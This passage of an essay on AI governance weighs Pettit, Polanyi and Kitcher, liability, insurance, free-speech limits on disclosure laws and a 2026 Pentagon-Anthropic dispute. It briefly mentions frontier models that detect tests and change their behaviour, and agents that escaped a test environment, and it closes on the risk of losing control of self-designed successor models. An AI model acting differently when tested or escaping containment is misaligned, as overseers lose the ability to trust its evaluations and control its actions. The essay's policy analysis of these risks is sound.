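The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known modern defence of the claim about power. He thinks people are unfree if somebody can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose master is kind. He argues that people can live freely under a powerful government only if they can challenge what it does, for example through courts and ombudsmen.

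Rost (2026) uses this idea in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* to assess how well people can control AI. One of his cases is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Judges in Wisconsin may consult it before sentencing. The defendant can appeal against the sentence but cannot inspect the program, because its maker treats the workings as a trade secret. Rost thinks disclosure would fix much of this problem, since anyone with statistical training could follow how the program reaches its estimates. He is less hopeful about frontier models, which can sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour.

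In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply Pettit's idea to the companies. They argue that outsiders need to be able to organise, get information from independent sources and rely on some separation of powers. Consultations run by the companies are a poor substitute. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for how Claude should behave, but it chose the topic and decided what to do with the answers. The exercise did not cover whether Anthropic should build a more powerful chatbot.

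### Polanyi's objection

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that scientists should answer to one another and not to the public. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he compares research to a huge jigsaw puzzle that several people want to finish quickly. If each person works alone on a share of the pieces, few will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group loses the others' ideas. They do best by working in sight of each other, so that each person can see what the others have fitted and decide what to try next. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results. Polanyi thought that a central authority would almost stop their progress.

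The scientists he describes still face discipline from one another. Each can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes the fields next to their own, and these overlaps connect subjects as distant as astronomy and medicine. Through these overlaps, scientists agree on common standards, which they enforce when they review papers and fill university posts.

Polanyi also thought that nobody could steer research towards public benefits, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945, someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. His fear of planning also had political roots. Fehér recounts that Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and was later horrified by the Lysenko affair, in which state direction corrupted Soviet genetics.

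This argument protects frontier developers less than it might seem to. Polanyi said it makes no difference whether research money is public or private as long as scientific opinion guides how it is spent, and he expressly excluded the work of industrial and government laboratories. The scientists he had in mind chose their own problems and published what they found. At a frontier developer, managers choose the main projects, and the company keeps many of its most valuable results secret, so other scientists cannot build on them. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks Polanyi's main conclusions need moderating but that his warnings about economic influence on science should be taken seriously.

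Polanyi accepted that a society could stop a whole branch of research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. So his point about unforeseeable discoveries is a much stronger argument against letting voters choose what scientists should discover than against checking whether a laboratory has a known danger under control.

### Owners and Kitcher's ideal

Owners can object more simply that the money is theirs. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that people with a right to their property may spend it on research that no democratic vote would choose. He adds that this holds "within certain constraints", and an obvious one is that the research must not endanger the neighbours. A chemist who pays for her own laboratory can decide which compounds to study, but a fire inspector may still check how she stores her explosives.

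Keren was replying to Philip Kitcher, the philosopher who has done most to defend democratic influence over research agendas. In *Scientific Research–Who Should Govern?*, Kitcher (2007) rejects both self-government by scientists and the faith that markets will pick the right questions. According to American Scientist's account of his view, scientists and their funders currently set the agenda together, an arrangement he calls external elitism. At a frontier developer, the people who control the money usually also run the company.

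Kitcher's alternative, "well-ordered science", is a thought experiment. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review by the philosopher Dale Jamieson in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out its steps. Citizens with different priorities learn what each line of research might achieve, listen to one another and try to agree on which problems matter most. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving them. A neutral arbitrator then draws up several possible research programmes, and the citizens vote. Science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one they would choose. Nobody has to hold this vote. Kitcher does not want a real majority to set the agenda, because he worries about a "tyranny of the ignorant".

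Medical research shows why he distrusts markets. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, start from an estimate that a new drug costs about $800 million to develop. If *N* people have a disease and each can pay *x* dollars, companies will ignore it when

*N* × *x* < 800,000,000

Leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, killed about 51,000 people in 2002. If they had been the only buyers of a new drug for it, each would have had to pay more than $15,000 to cover the cost of developing it, yet most people with the disease lived on less than $2 a day. In 2001 the world spent about $6 on malaria research for every year of healthy life lost to malaria, compared with $102 for diabetes. AI developers may likewise neglect work that mainly benefits people who will never buy anything from them.

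But Kitcher's ideal is hard to apply. Keren points out that we are bad at predicting what such well-informed citizens would decide, so he would use the thought experiment only as a warning sign. If they would clearly reject the current agenda, something may have gone wrong. Jamieson complains that Kitcher says too little about privately sponsored research, and *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* argues that he gave too little weight to how commercial science has become. The neglect of malaria is a good reason for governments to fund malaria research, but a weaker reason to order a company to do it.

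Ordinary citizens can handle questions about safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier gene-splicing experiments planned at its universities. It appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The residents decided how safe the experiments needed to be and left the scientific questions to the scientists. In early 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the city's rules applied to private laboratories too. Many biotechnology companies later set up in Cambridge.

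### Competition and the freedom to leave

A developer could accept all of this and still deny that it has much power, because customers who dislike Claude can switch to a rival in an afternoon, while citizens cannot leave their government so easily. Competition does limit what a company can charge and how badly it can treat its users. The freedom to leave would be a good answer if the only complaint about Anthropic were that Claude refused too many requests.

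Competition between developers does not help people who never chose to deal with them. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, and Australians could not protect Medicare's files by cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions. Competition may also increase the danger. If ten developers each ran an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. By their own account, competition was weakening each company's control over the pace, and it did not give outsiders any control.

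The claim about power needs limits. A new supermarket may put every baker in town out of business, but few people think it owes the bakers a hearing. If AI takes people's jobs, the response may be retraining or new taxes, which legislators can decide on without supervising research. Small developers with weak models do not hold much power over anyone, which is a reason to regulate only above some threshold.

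Sceptics can add that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. On Pettit's view, the capacity to do harm is enough, but somebody has to show that a company has that capacity, which would be difficult if developers denied it. Anthropic warned of catastrophic risks in its prospectus, so it can hardly argue that they are too far-fetched to inspect.

### Liability, insurance and reputation

People can already sue a company that harms them, and this may be enough protection by itself. An advantage of liability over regulation is that officials do not have to work out the right safeguards in advance, since a company that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to use its own knowledge to prevent one. Courts are also public and can question, judge and punish.

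Liability for damages does not give a company enough reason to prevent harm that could exceed everything it owns. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion safeguard would halve that chance. On average, the safeguard prevents $5 billion of damage, so it is worth buying. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so the safeguard reduces its own expected loss by only $500 million. A company that cared only about money would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability is weaker still if victims cannot prove which model caused the harm, and damages do little for people who have died.

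Requiring AI developers to buy insurance could add scrutiny. Nineteenth-century insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered because explosions cost them money, and an AI insurer might inspect a developer for the same reason. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Anthropic warned its investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover one. Nuclear power faced a similar problem. American reactor owners must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion of damage from an accident, but Congress still required licences and inspections.

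Investors and customers can also punish a company for recklessness. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* cites a study of 52 listed American companies, which found steadier share prices at those with formal arrangements for handling risks to society. That suggests investors may value such arrangements, although well-run companies may simply have both. A steady share price is also little guide to risks that have not yet materialised. Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors consider speed more often than danger when they value companies.

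Reputational pressure also works only if people find out what a company has done. Journalists cannot force a company to open its files, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Liability, insurance and publicity all make developers more careful, which leaves less for a regulator to do, but none of them lets the woman in Chicago contest a dangerous training run before it starts.

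### Whether disclosure laws violate free speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a state could require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make companies give opinions on disputed subjects.

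Two rulings against California in 2024, both from the federal appeals court for the western states, could make AI disclosure laws harder to defend in court. The first concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. X sued, and the court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce them. The second concerned a law that required online businesses to report on whether their products might expose children to harmful material. The court blocked that requirement even though the reports were meant for officials, not the public.

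AI developers have had less success so far. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

If a developer challenged SB 53, the state could probably defend the duty to publish a model's release date or report an incident, because these are facts about a product. A company's explanation of how it judges catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. But SB 53 lets the company reach its own view and requires it to describe its own policy, while the social media law pressed companies to take positions on political controversies. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring more data and less written explanation. They could also give inspectors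 a right to read existing records, which would not force the company to say anything. The free-speech objection is therefore a reason to choose some methods of accountability over others, but it does not show that developers should be exempt from accountability.

### The cost of giving up secrets

Disclosure can help thieves and rivals. If only American developers had to publish their methods, some of the benefit would go to Chinese ones.

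A company can avoid much of this damage by showing its secrets to an inspector instead of publishing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer keep a record of each important decision, which a supervisor reads in full. The public gets a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The developer can withhold details if it states why and for how long, but it cannot hide that the record exists.

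Sharing secrets with officials also carries some risk. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and traded on unpublished company results. A regulator that held technical details from every frontier developer would be an even more attractive target. Inspectors could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company and taking no copies. The federal laboratory also has secrets, and it still has to let cleared inspectors and members of Congress see them.

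### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials may also use oversight to punish their opponents. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the clearest warning so far, though it began as an argument over a contract.

In January the Pentagon decided that its AI suppliers should allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic already worked with the armed forces, but would not let them use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to drop the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems.

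The Pentagon said it had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic feared, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a private company having a say in military operations. It argued that elected leaders and the law should determine how the armed forces use a tool, and that commanders could not risk a supplier refusing during a crisis.

Anthropic replied that existing law did not settle the matter, because agencies can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and purchases, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. It also said its models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves. It thought the government was contradicting itself, because officials had called Claude a danger to national security while threatening to use emergency powers to keep it available.

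The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a point about accountability. Voters did not choose Dario Amodei, and it would be odd if every arms supplier could veto military policy. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, giving more weight to the Pentagon's need to control its suppliers during a war.

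Just Security criticises both. It describes the designation as overreach that many saw as retaliation, and notes that Anthropic weakened its safety policy in the same week and that the armed forces had already used its model in operations in Venezuela and Iran. It calls for oversight bodies that are independent of companies and governments, choose their own members and are paid for from an industry-wide fund. The article's author, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, offers that board as a flawed blueprint. Such bodies would be harder for a president to capture, but a body "answerable only to the public interest" would have its own accountability problem, because it would not have to explain itself to anyone in particular.

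The dispute does not show that the public would be safer without a regulator. The administration used powers over purchasing that it already had and would keep even if Congress never passed another AI law. A regulator with a narrow job and fixed terms for its leaders would give officials fewer chances to retaliate than the current improvised measures do. Its powers could still be abused, so they should be no wider than the danger requires.

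### Answering for harm and choosing the research

How broad those powers should be depends on whether the public is entitled only to require developers to keep others safe, or also to choose what they work on. Most of the arguments support only the safety requirement.

| Argument | Should developers answer for harm? | Should the public choose their research? |
|---|---|---|
| People should be able to contest a power that endangers them | Yes | Only where the project itself is the danger |
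| A company cannot pay for a catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Companies neglect research that does not pay | Has little bearing | Supports public funding more than orders to companies |
| Taxpayers are paying | Yes, and for the spending too | Yes, for the part they pay for |
| Nobody can foresee discoveries | Has little bearing | No |
| Owners may spend their own money | Yes, because owners may not endanger others | No |

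Drug companies already work under such a division. The US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug or take it off the market. Rost rates the agency's regulation of medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability. But the agency does not tell companies which diseases to study, so a company can have an excellent safety record and still do nothing about leishmaniasis. Governments and charities try to fill that gap with their own money.

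The division fails when the choice of project creates the danger. If Anthropic lets Claude design and train its successor with little human involvement, it is choosing a research method, which would normally be the company's own decision. But that method could make people lose control of the system, and there may be no finished product to inspect until it is too late. A regulator responsible only for preventing harm would need the power to refuse that experiment or to require human approval at each stage. It would not need to judge whether Anthropic should work on chess or translation.
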